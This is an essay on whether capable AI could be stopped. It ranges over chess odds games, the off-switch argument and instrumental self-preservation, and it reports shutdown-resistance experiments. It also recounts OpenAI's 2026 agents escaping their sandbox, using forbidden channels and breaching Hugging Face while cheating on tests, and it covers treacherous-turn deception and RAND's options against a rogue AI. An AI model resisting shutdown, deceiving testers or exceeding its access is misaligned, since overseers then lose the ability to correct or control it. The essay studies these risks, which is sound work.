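Chess offers a way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without one of their own pieces. By the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), each side begins with 39 points of material besides the king. A player who starts without a rook has 34, so the opponent has about 15% more material.

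The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Chess players have ratings, and the expected score of a player rated d points below the opponent is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

The blogger titotal, whose chess rating was about 1,100, could expect to win about one game in 1.3 million against the chess engine Stockfish, rated 3,549, if both sides started with the same pieces. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, titotal did about as well as Stockfish, but with an extra rook, titotal needed around fifty attempts to win once. Titotal concluded that no intelligence can overcome a big enough shortage of resources, and that a rogue AI caught early might be like a player facing humanity without a queen.

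But Stockfish isn't designed to play with missing pieces. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, have since trained versions of it specifically for this. The table gives their results, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

| What Leela gave up | Human's extra material | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
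| Knight | 8% | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | 8% | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | A few minutes | 14–2 |
| Rook | 15% | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 15% | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 15% | 17 players, from good club players to an international master | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
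| Queen, in return for a knight | 20% | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Queen | 30% | Nakamura | Even less | Drawn match |

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the Lenderman result, and Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports Nakamura's three matches. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds-playing versions of Leela, also describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), titled players lost hundreds of games before Xiong won the prize.

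A side that starts without a rook should lose against perfect play. Leela wins anyway by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 90-minute games in which everyone who started a rook ahead and beat Leela played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with more than 90%. The difference between Leela and Stockfish in these games seems to come mostly from training for this situation, since both are far stronger than any human in ordinary chess.

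People do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. Judging by its opponents' ratings, Leela without a rook played about 600 rating points better in three-minute games than in 90-minute ones, although it moved quickly in both. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an international master with an extra rook and hours to think would be an even match for Leela. If this carries over to the real world, a machine would gain most from its intelligence in a fast-moving crisis, and people would do better if they could slow events down.

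Extra pieces are also worth more to players who know how to use them. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. Humanity has all the armies, factories and power stations, so its material advantage over a new AI system would be much bigger than 15% or even 30%. The value of that advantage would depend on whether governments noticed the danger and agreed on what to do, and humanity might use it more like the eight-year-old than the master.

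Politics differs from chess in ways that help both sides of this debate. Chess players can see the whole board, and they can't invent new pieces or recruit their opponent's. titotal thinks that secrets, inventions and betrayal favour the cleverer side in real conflicts. The conquest of Mexico fits this, because Cortés won mostly with other people's soldiers. People can also get around rules in the real world. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* lists ways to get a high score without playing well, such as steering the ball with magnets or replacing the machine with a fake.

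On the other hand, Leela had played an enormous number of practice games before it met Nakamura, whereas nobody can practise taking over the world. Leela's pieces also always obeyed, but a ruler's soldiers may not. And in chess, the stronger side can't end the game by cutting off its opponent's electricity.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics now shows, as chess programs can't, whether machines would also surpass people in open-ended work, where nobody has written down the possible moves. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the result also settles two other famous conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle round. Human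 mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November. In December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that solved the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

So human ability in mathematics was far below the limit. These results go beyond what the best individuals could do, because every mathematician alive had been free to attempt the same problems. Grace had noticed this possibility in 2022. If no person can solve a problem above level 9, then humanity as a whole can't either, and the first machine to reach level 10 overtakes everyone at once. Building a bomb is different, because a hundred thousand ordinary workers can together do what no genius could do alone.

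Solving a harder problem doesn't always bring much practical power, however. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published another result in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), whose proof originally came from an internal Anthropic model. Part of it concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had assumed that the number of steps must grow essentially as the cube of the number of points, and the proof lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. This is a major discovery about computation. But for a network of a billion points, it reduces the work by a factor of 1,000,000,000^0.0005, or about 1.01, which saves about 1%, ignoring any extra overhead in the new method.

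Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a machine that can only think, because it requires no laboratory and nobody's permission. A proof-checking program can confirm each step, so a system can try millions of ideas and quickly find which ones work. OpenAI's models put their October proof into checkable form within a day. Much of programming and hacking is similar, and gains there could lead fairly directly to money or access.

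In fields that need data, the gains from greater intelligence depend on whether someone has already collected the data. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method, after training on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. A more intelligent system could probably learn much more than people have from some other existing collections of data. But data on how a new drug affects people over ten years won't exist until ten years after people start taking it.

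Winning people's consent is even less like mathematics. An AI could write a flawless plan for reforming a country's pensions, but no program could check that voters would accept it. The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that AI could surpass people at the technical part of such a plan, but very little evidence that it could persuade voters to accept it. The persuasion experiments are a better guide to that.

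### Being better than the opponents

Most of the limits in this section apply to people too. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if chaos made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either, yet they have built a civilisation in a world full of chaotic systems. A machine that couldn't forecast next month's weather would be no worse off than the people trying to stop it, who couldn't forecast it either.

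Acting can also take the place of predicting. One reader Hanania quotes observes that you can drive from Los Angeles to New York without a model of every other driver, by heading north-east and watching for collisions in the next few seconds. Good pinball players trap the ball with a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that they know will return it, instead of calculating where it will bounce. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says the best players can keep a game going for days. Physicists do something similar when they use fast-acting magnets to hold a cloud of hot, chaotic gas inside a fusion reactor.

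Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* note that this kind of control soon fails once the controller loses contact with the chaotic system, and that other people who are watching closely can undo the controller's changes. People, unlike a pinball, can also try to escape control. A government that suspected an AI system of manipulating its ministers could replace them or cut off their contact with the system for a while.

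An AI system wouldn't need perfect foresight to gain control. It would need to be enough better than its opponents to make up for their other advantages. As another commenter on the pinball article puts it, the AI only has to beat humans, not physics. Those humans would have AI systems of their own, though, and Grace argues that people with the best available tools are the right comparison. People would also learn from their losses, as Xiong did when he had a losing score against Leela on his first day, then came back and won the prize. But Xiong was able to play again after losing, and a society that lost control of its armies or its power supply might not be able to recover.

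## Why does "just turn it off" convince people, and would an AI have reason to prevent it?

The simplest defence against a dangerous machine is to cut off the electricity, which a society could not do if it had lost control of its power supply. People have suggested this defence for about as long as they have worried about intelligent machines. Turing mentioned it on 15 May 1951 in a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow radio service. Its broadcasts typically had around 90,000 listeners, according to Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004).

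Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He said people might be able to keep such machines in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads the remark about the power as a joke with some common sense in it. Turning off the power was easy to imagine at the time. Jones quotes another speaker in the series, Maurice Wilkes, as saying that you could count the electronic computers then in operation on one hand. In its early days, Wilkes's own machine usually broke down after only a few minutes.

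Later defenders have been more confident. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked about an AI wiping out humanity. He thought people would notice, and added, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" (quoted by Swoboda and colleagues). By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he worried mainly about people misusing it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell described "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common reply he heard from other AI researchers.

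In September 2026 President Trump gave the same answer when asked about AI going rogue. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," he said, according to Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes a shorter version and takes it as a hint at the emergency brakes AI companies are developing. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu also wants an off switch, but he doesn't assume there will be one. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes him as calling it "imperative" that AI systems have one.

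### Why the idea is persuasive

Every computer that most people have used stops when it loses power. A superintelligence without electricity would stop too, just as a phone does when its battery is flat. The machine can't physically prevent anyone from unplugging it, while the people who run it own the building, the fuse box and the keys. They don't even need to understand the system to shut it down, since a caretaker who couldn't follow its mathematics could still throw the circuit breaker.

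This is a much bigger advantage than an extra rook, and people who worry about superintelligence sometimes dismiss it too quickly. Russell says that we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. But a game of Go starts out roughly even, while in a contest over an off switch one side already holds the switch. A better comparison would be a game in which AlphaGo's opponent had already covered most of the board.

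The off switch has an excellent record, but nearly all of it comes from machines that had no reason to interfere with the switch and couldn't have planned to. It is therefore little evidence that the switch would work on a machine that tried to interfere.

People may also wrongly picture AI as a single object in one place, like the robot Trump talked about. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull." Few people have tried to switch off a system that someone else owns and thousands of other people are using.

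### What has to go right

To stop a dangerous system, somebody has to notice the danger and know where the system is running. That person also needs access to the machines, the authority to stop them, and the willingness to use that authority, and has to act before the damage happens.

These conditions can fail even when the machine isn't resisting. On 1 August 2012, old code on one of Knight Capital's eight servers began sending millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, because the American trading firm had put new software on only the other seven. Automatic emails had mentioned an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. The engineers couldn't tell which server was at fault, and at one point they made things worse by removing the new software from the seven that were working. Knight owned the machines and badly wanted to stop them, but doing so took about 45 minutes,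 and the firm lost more than $440 million.

A harmful AI system is harder to notice when it does its damage quietly or gains influence in small steps that each look harmless. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The team evidently had no such warning at the time.

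Finding every place where a system runs is hard partly because engineers design systems to survive accidents. A well-designed online service has backups that keep it running when a server fails or a building loses power, and they also keep it running when somebody cuts the power on purpose. Software is also easy to copy. Once other people have the files, the original developer may not know how many copies exist, and the problem is worse if a copy can make further copies.

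"We can turn it off" doesn't specify who has the authority to do it. A technician standing next to the circuit breaker may not be allowed to touch it, and the executive who could give the order may be asleep on another continent. Other people might also try to keep the system running. Its owner's lawyers might contest a shutdown order, and users who are fond of it might protest. In an extreme case, an army that relied on the system might guard it.

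Willingness may be the weakest of these conditions, because people come to depend on useful machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Switching off an AI system that ran much of a country's banking or transport could be like causing such an outage deliberately. Suppose this would cost £5 billion but remove a 1% chance of a £1 trillion disaster. The expected saving is £10 billion, so it's worth doing. But an official who valued their job might well wait for better evidence, because everyone would see the loss but not the disaster it may have prevented.

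Waiting for evidence takes time, and some systems can do serious damage quickly. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. An AI system that was improving quickly, or acting in many places at once, could do a great deal of harm after the first warning, before people had decided how to respond.

If the six conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. In practice they aren't independent, since a company that has rehearsed an emergency shutdown will probably do better on all of them. Still, "just turn it off" sounds like one step because people imagine they are already standing by the switch.

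### Fetching the coffee

A system that understands what the off switch does and has a reason to stop people from using it is a more worrying possibility than an accident like Knight's, where the software has no goal of staying on.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist shutdown unless its designers took special care, because it can't play chess when it is off. Russell's version, which Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, is about a robot that fetches coffee. An intelligent enough robot will realise that it will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death and nobody told it to survive. Staying on is an instrumental goal, useful for curing cancer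 and calculating the digits of pi as well as for fetching coffee.

But an AI's reason to prevent shutdown may not be strong enough to act on. Suppose the coffee robot has a 1% chance of being switched off on the way. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of success from 99% to 100%. If tampering with the switch carried a 2% risk of breaking the robot, it would do better to leave the switch alone.

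An AI has a stronger reason to prevent shutdown if its goal has no natural end. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi for as long as possible, and which faces a 1% chance of shutdown each year, has a 63% chance of being shut down within a century. Quite a large risk now could be worth taking to avoid that.

Some goals give an AI no reason to prevent being switched off. A robot whose goal is for its owner to have coffee, whoever brings it, should have no reason to resist being replaced by a better robot. Russell says only that "more or less any definite objective" creates the incentive to avoid shutdown, and Conitzer emphasizes the "more or less".

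A machine can learn to avoid its own end without being programmed to. Conitzer cites a study of game-playing programs that were rewarded only for satisfying their curiosity. They learned to avoid dying, even though death merely sent them back to the start of the game. The start had become so familiar that returning there earned them little reward. The programs and games were simple, but avoiding death still helped with a goal that had nothing to do with survival.

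### Good behaviour while the switch still works

A capable system that wanted to keep running wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown openly. If it expected people to turn it off for misbehaving, its best plan might be to behave well until they could no longer turn it off. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

This possibility makes good behaviour less reassuring. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new system is biding its time, and it behaves perfectly through a month of testing. If a system that was biding its time would certainly have done the same, you have learned nothing, and your estimate should stay at 10%. If such a system would have had a 50% chance of slipping up during the month, your estimate should fall to about 5%. So the value of the test depends on how well the system can hide its intentions, which is what you most want to know.

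Volkswagen's diesel cars did something like this without any intelligence. The company's engineers wrote software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. By the time regulators exposed it in 2015, there were about 11 million of these cars. The engineers were responsible for the deception, since the software had no goals of its own.

But waiting is risky for a machine. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a developer might retire a model that was waiting for the perfect moment, or retrain it to have different goals. To carry out the plan, the system would need to care about events well beyond its current task, understand its situation, and keep its intentions out of any written reasoning that people check. A system that did only some of these things well might give itself away early.

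### LeCun, Pinker and Gallow

Some people reject the idea that a machine would care whether it was running. Russell quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" unless people build them in. He also quotes Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Evolution gave humans a fear of death and a taste for rank because ancestors who had them left more children. Computer programs have no such history, and plenty of very intelligent people have no wish to dominate anybody.

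This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition. But the coffee robot has neither ambition nor instincts. Russell answers that a machine will pursue self-preservation as a step towards whatever objective people give it. LeCun would have to show that designers can choose objectives for which self-preservation isn't worthwhile.

In a 2019 Facebook exchange with Russell, LeCun argued that people clever enough to build such a machine wouldn't be foolish enough to give it an objective without safeguards. Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's advice about an all-powerful malevolent computer: "don't build one". LeCun and Pinker both assume that designers know what they are building. That assumption was safer for programs that people wrote line by line. Language models learn from human writing, in which nearly every character, and a fair number of fictional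 computers, would rather live than die. A model could pick up something that looks like a survival instinct without anyone deciding to put it there.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has a more technical objection to the step from having any goal to wanting to stay running. In a 2024 paper, he imagined a superintelligence with randomly selected desires and used decision theory to work out which choices it would be likely to favour. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and keep more options open for later. But he found no general bias towards self-preservation. Roughly speaking, a machine with random desires might just as easily prefer a future in which it doesn't exist.

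The third bias can still favour staying on. Suppose that shutdown leads to one possible future, that staying on lets the machine choose among three others, and that it ranks all four at random. Three times out of four, the future it ranks highest will require staying on. But this result depends on how you count futures. If a robot's only goal is for the coffee to arrive, it distinguishes only two kinds of future, those with the coffee and those without, however many ways there are to reach each.

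Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. That seems right for random desires, but developers won't choose an AI system's desires at random. They train systems to finish long tasks, and staying on helps with nearly all of those. They can also train systems to accept shutdown. Both kinds of training are under way in the same models, so we can't predict which will have the stronger effect by counting possible goals.

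### The off-switch game

If a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, perhaps designers should make it less certain of its goal. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell described a simple game that shows how this could work. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

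Suppose the robot thinks its planned action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore has a positive reason, separate from obedience, to leave the switch alone. The human knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot can learn about it from whether the human switches it off.

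Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, sometimes stopping a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is worth more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. A human who is wrong 10% of the time is well worth consulting, but one who decides by tossing a coin is not, because deferring to that human is worth only 1.

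The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, and this is true for any level of confidence. If the robot thinks its action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring beats acting only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the human has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. The table shows what happens as the robot grows more confident while the human is still wrong 10% of the time.

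| Robot's confidence that its action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | Act |

Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by deferring to a human. A perfect human would only agree with it, and an imperfect one might wrongly overrule it.

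This is dangerous when the robot is confident but wrong, because it will treat the human's decision to switch it off as the mistake. If the human reaches for the switch, a robot that was 60% confident that its action was good should lower its confidence to 14% and accept being stopped. A robot that was 99% confident should still be about 92% confident, and by its own calculation it would do better to carry on.

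So a designer would have to keep the machine uncertain about the right things while it learned more about people, and nobody has a dependable way to do that. In the game, the robot also starts out wanting what is best for the human, but getting a machine to want that is a large part of the problem designers are trying to solve. Conitzer adds that deferring works only if people can judge when an AI system should be off and will act on that judgment. They may find it hard to assess a system cleverer than they are, and they may not want to give up its benefits.

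### A machine that wants to be off

Conitzer's own, odder proposal is to make shutdown the system's main goal, with useful work as a second-best goal for when it can't achieve shutdown.

The system would sit inside two nested virtual enclosures, a fairly weak inner one and an outer one as strong as possible, with an off button between them. A system of modest ability couldn't reach the button, so it would do the work. A system clever enough to be dangerous would escape the inner enclosure, press the button and stop. Conitzer wants every worrying ability to provide an easy route to the button. For example, the designers could set up a public web page and shut the system down as soon as anyone visited it. A system that gained free use of the web, or learned to talk people into doing things for it, would use that ability to turn itself off.

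He acknowledges that this could go wrong. A system with a strong goal of being off might first do something drastic to make sure nobody could turn it on again. Training might also fail to give the system the intended goal. And if a company's expensive new model kept switching itself off, the company might make the button harder to reach and restart the model, until after a few rounds the button no longer protected anyone. Even so, the proposal is a useful counterexample to the claim that any goal makes a machine protect itself.

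### What the shutdown tests found

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test whether real AI models resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. It gave each model a simple task and arranged for a shutdown before the model could finish. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Some did so even when told not to, in up to 97% of trials under one set of conditions, while others seldom or never did. In 2026 Palisade reported that a language model controlling a robot dog behaved similarly in some trials.

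In 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in a simulated company. Models from every developer at least occasionally took harmful action when they learned that the company planned to replace them or that its goals conflicted with theirs. But Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to achieve their goals, so the test doesn't measure how often models would do this in an ordinary office.

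Researchers disagree about what this behaviour means. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined one of Palisade's tests and suspected that the models were confused by their instructions, which told them to complete their tasks but also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped interfering. On this view, the models had interfered because they guessed wrong about which instruction mattered more, not because they wanted to survive.

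Palisade replied that confusion can't be the full explanation. Clearer instructions reduced the interference but didn't eliminate it in every model. Models were also more likely to interfere when they were told that they would never run again after the shutdown. That should make no difference if a model is interfering only to finish its task, but it might if the model is imitating how characters in stories react to such news.

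The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A model that interferes with its shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what Russell expected of the coffee robot, which didn't care about its own survival either, so this explanation isn't very reassuring. The explanation does matter for what to do next, because better instructions can correct a misunderstanding but might not change a goal. One way to tell whether a model wants to finish its task or to keep running would be to schedule the shutdown for after the task is done. Only a model that wanted to keep running would then have a reason to interfere.

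Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 took the harmful action in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. A model may therefore behave better when it thinks researchers are watching. If so, a low rate in a test isn't very reassuring. In other experiments, a model might misbehave because it thinks the researchers want it to play a villain, which would make the rate too high. These researchers built switches that a model could interfere with, so their results show how often a model tries to, but they are very little evidence about whether it could stop a company's engineers from turning off a data centre.

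## Could a capable AI system be switched off in practice?

Whether people could stop a capable AI system depends largely on where it is running and who controls the machines. A company can cut the power to its own servers, but not to a copy on a stranger's computer in another country. The four main cases, from easiest to hardest to stop, are a model on its owner's servers, agents with access to outside systems, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), and a rogue AI spread over many machines.

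### A model on its owner's servers

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). He thinks such measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Hussein Abbass agrees about systems that one operator fully controls.

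A language model does nothing unless a program is running it on a set of chips, a process called inference. Engineers can switch the model off by stopping that program, usually without unplugging any hardware. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay on a disk. The company can restart the model later, so shutting it down over a false alarm doesn't destroy anything.

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all users of two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using them after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. The department lifted the controls later that month and the models became available again.

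So a government can get a leading model withdrawn from the public, even with a rule that wasn't designed for that. But this doesn't necessarily stop every copy, since a company can keep running the model for its own staff. No one reported that the models tried to prevent their withdrawal.

### Agents with access to outside systems

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, such as by sending emails or running programs. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP, which wrote the RTL Today article, that whoever deploys an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. He said stopping it gets more complicated once it has acted outside its original environment. Without its model, the agent can't make new decisions, but a program it started on someone else's server may keep running, and a password it copied will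 still work until someone changes it.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. During the testing, agents got out of their isolated environment. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

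| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages through a forbidden channel, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI closes some security gaps and resumes testing |
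| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |

OpenAI began to stop the tests about seven weeks after its staff first saw agents misbehaving, and eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents took tens of thousands of actions over one weekend. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model.

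OpenAI had the means to stop its agents all along. In May and June, the people who saw the warning signs didn't understand them, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the forbidden messages. Once the company understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

Stopping the agents didn't undo what they had done. They had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and copied some private data to a public page. They had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where a system acting to avoid shutdown might have tried to interfere with the tools for stopping it. OpenAI attributes the behaviour mainly to attempts to cheat on very hard tests. The incident is therefore good evidence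 about how slowly people can react, but it provides little evidence about how well they could stop a system that was resisting shutdown.

### An open-weight model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and fit on an ordinary one-terabyte hard drive. Running the model well takes a server with several expensive chips, but anybody can rent such a server.

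An AI model is hard to take back once copies of its weights have spread. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had leaked them. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating. If 100,000 people had a model and 99.9% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100 would still have it, and any of them could share it again.

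Governments could still ask download sites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run the model, which would probably stop most ordinary use. These requests would have much less effect on someone running the model on their own hardware, or on a cloud company in a country that didn't cooperate.

OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Nobody can withdraw an open model, but people can also use it to defend themselves. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence. A company under attack from one developer's AI might want a model that no developer could turn off.

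### A rogue AI spread over many machines

Papernot imagines AI being used to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would have to stop every copy at the same time. Suppose a rogue AI is running on 10,000 machines and can double that number every day. If defenders clean 99% of them, 100 remain, and a week later the AI is back on more than 10,000.

Computer worms have proved hard to get rid of even though they have no intelligence. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from 2008. Security companies and internet registries contained it by working together to block the web addresses through which its makers could send it instructions, but about ten years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines.

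In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He assumes a worst case in which an AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens people on a huge scale, and can keep running without human maintenance.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The strongest pulses reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and so the voltage to about 50. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land would take

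0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Covering the mainland United States alone with electromagnetic pulses would take 50 to 100 nuclear detonations. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the power grids and communications that people needed to fight back, while the AI survived on shielded machines or backups. Vermeer concludes that using these pulses may not be a viable option.

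Shutting down the global internet would, at best, stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Stop the routing of traffic.** The US government would need control over nearly all of the largest network companies, most of which are probably based abroad.
- **Shut down the address directory.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve are American. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. A clever AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
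- **Disconnect the physical links.** Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

None of these would remove the AI from the machines it was already on. People would also have to organise the clean-up without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to work without it.

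Vermeer's third option is "tool AI", meaning narrow AI systems with little or no independence. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would track the rogue AI down and delete it. The defenders would have one real advantage, since they could give their system whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. But their system might lose if they kept it under tight control, and if they gave it enough freedom to win, it might become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks tool AI is very speculative but more likely to work than the other options.

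Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is extremely important. These conclusions are about global measures that one country could take quickly by itself. He deliberately left out cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks is likely to be an important part of any real response.

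An AI would also be harder to stop in Vermeer's scenario than in one that could happen soon. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. That would take more than thirty good laptops, constantly exchanging data over slow connections. A very large model would therefore run much better on servers with AI chips. There are far fewer of these than laptops, and their owners might notice that somebody else was using them. Smaller models could run unnoticed in many more places, so this protection will weaken if they become more capable. And as long as an AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips, people could stop it in ways that Vermeer's scenario rules out.

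*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or an AI was responsible. Many said that if it was a rogue AI, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far.

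The exercise's designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the pessimism is little independent evidence that a real AI could spread as far. The difficulty of identifying who was responsible seems more realistic. After the Hugging Face break-in, the public waited five days to learn whose model was involved, even though Hugging Face and OpenAI were both American companies and OpenAI volunteered the information.

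### Why people might leave it running

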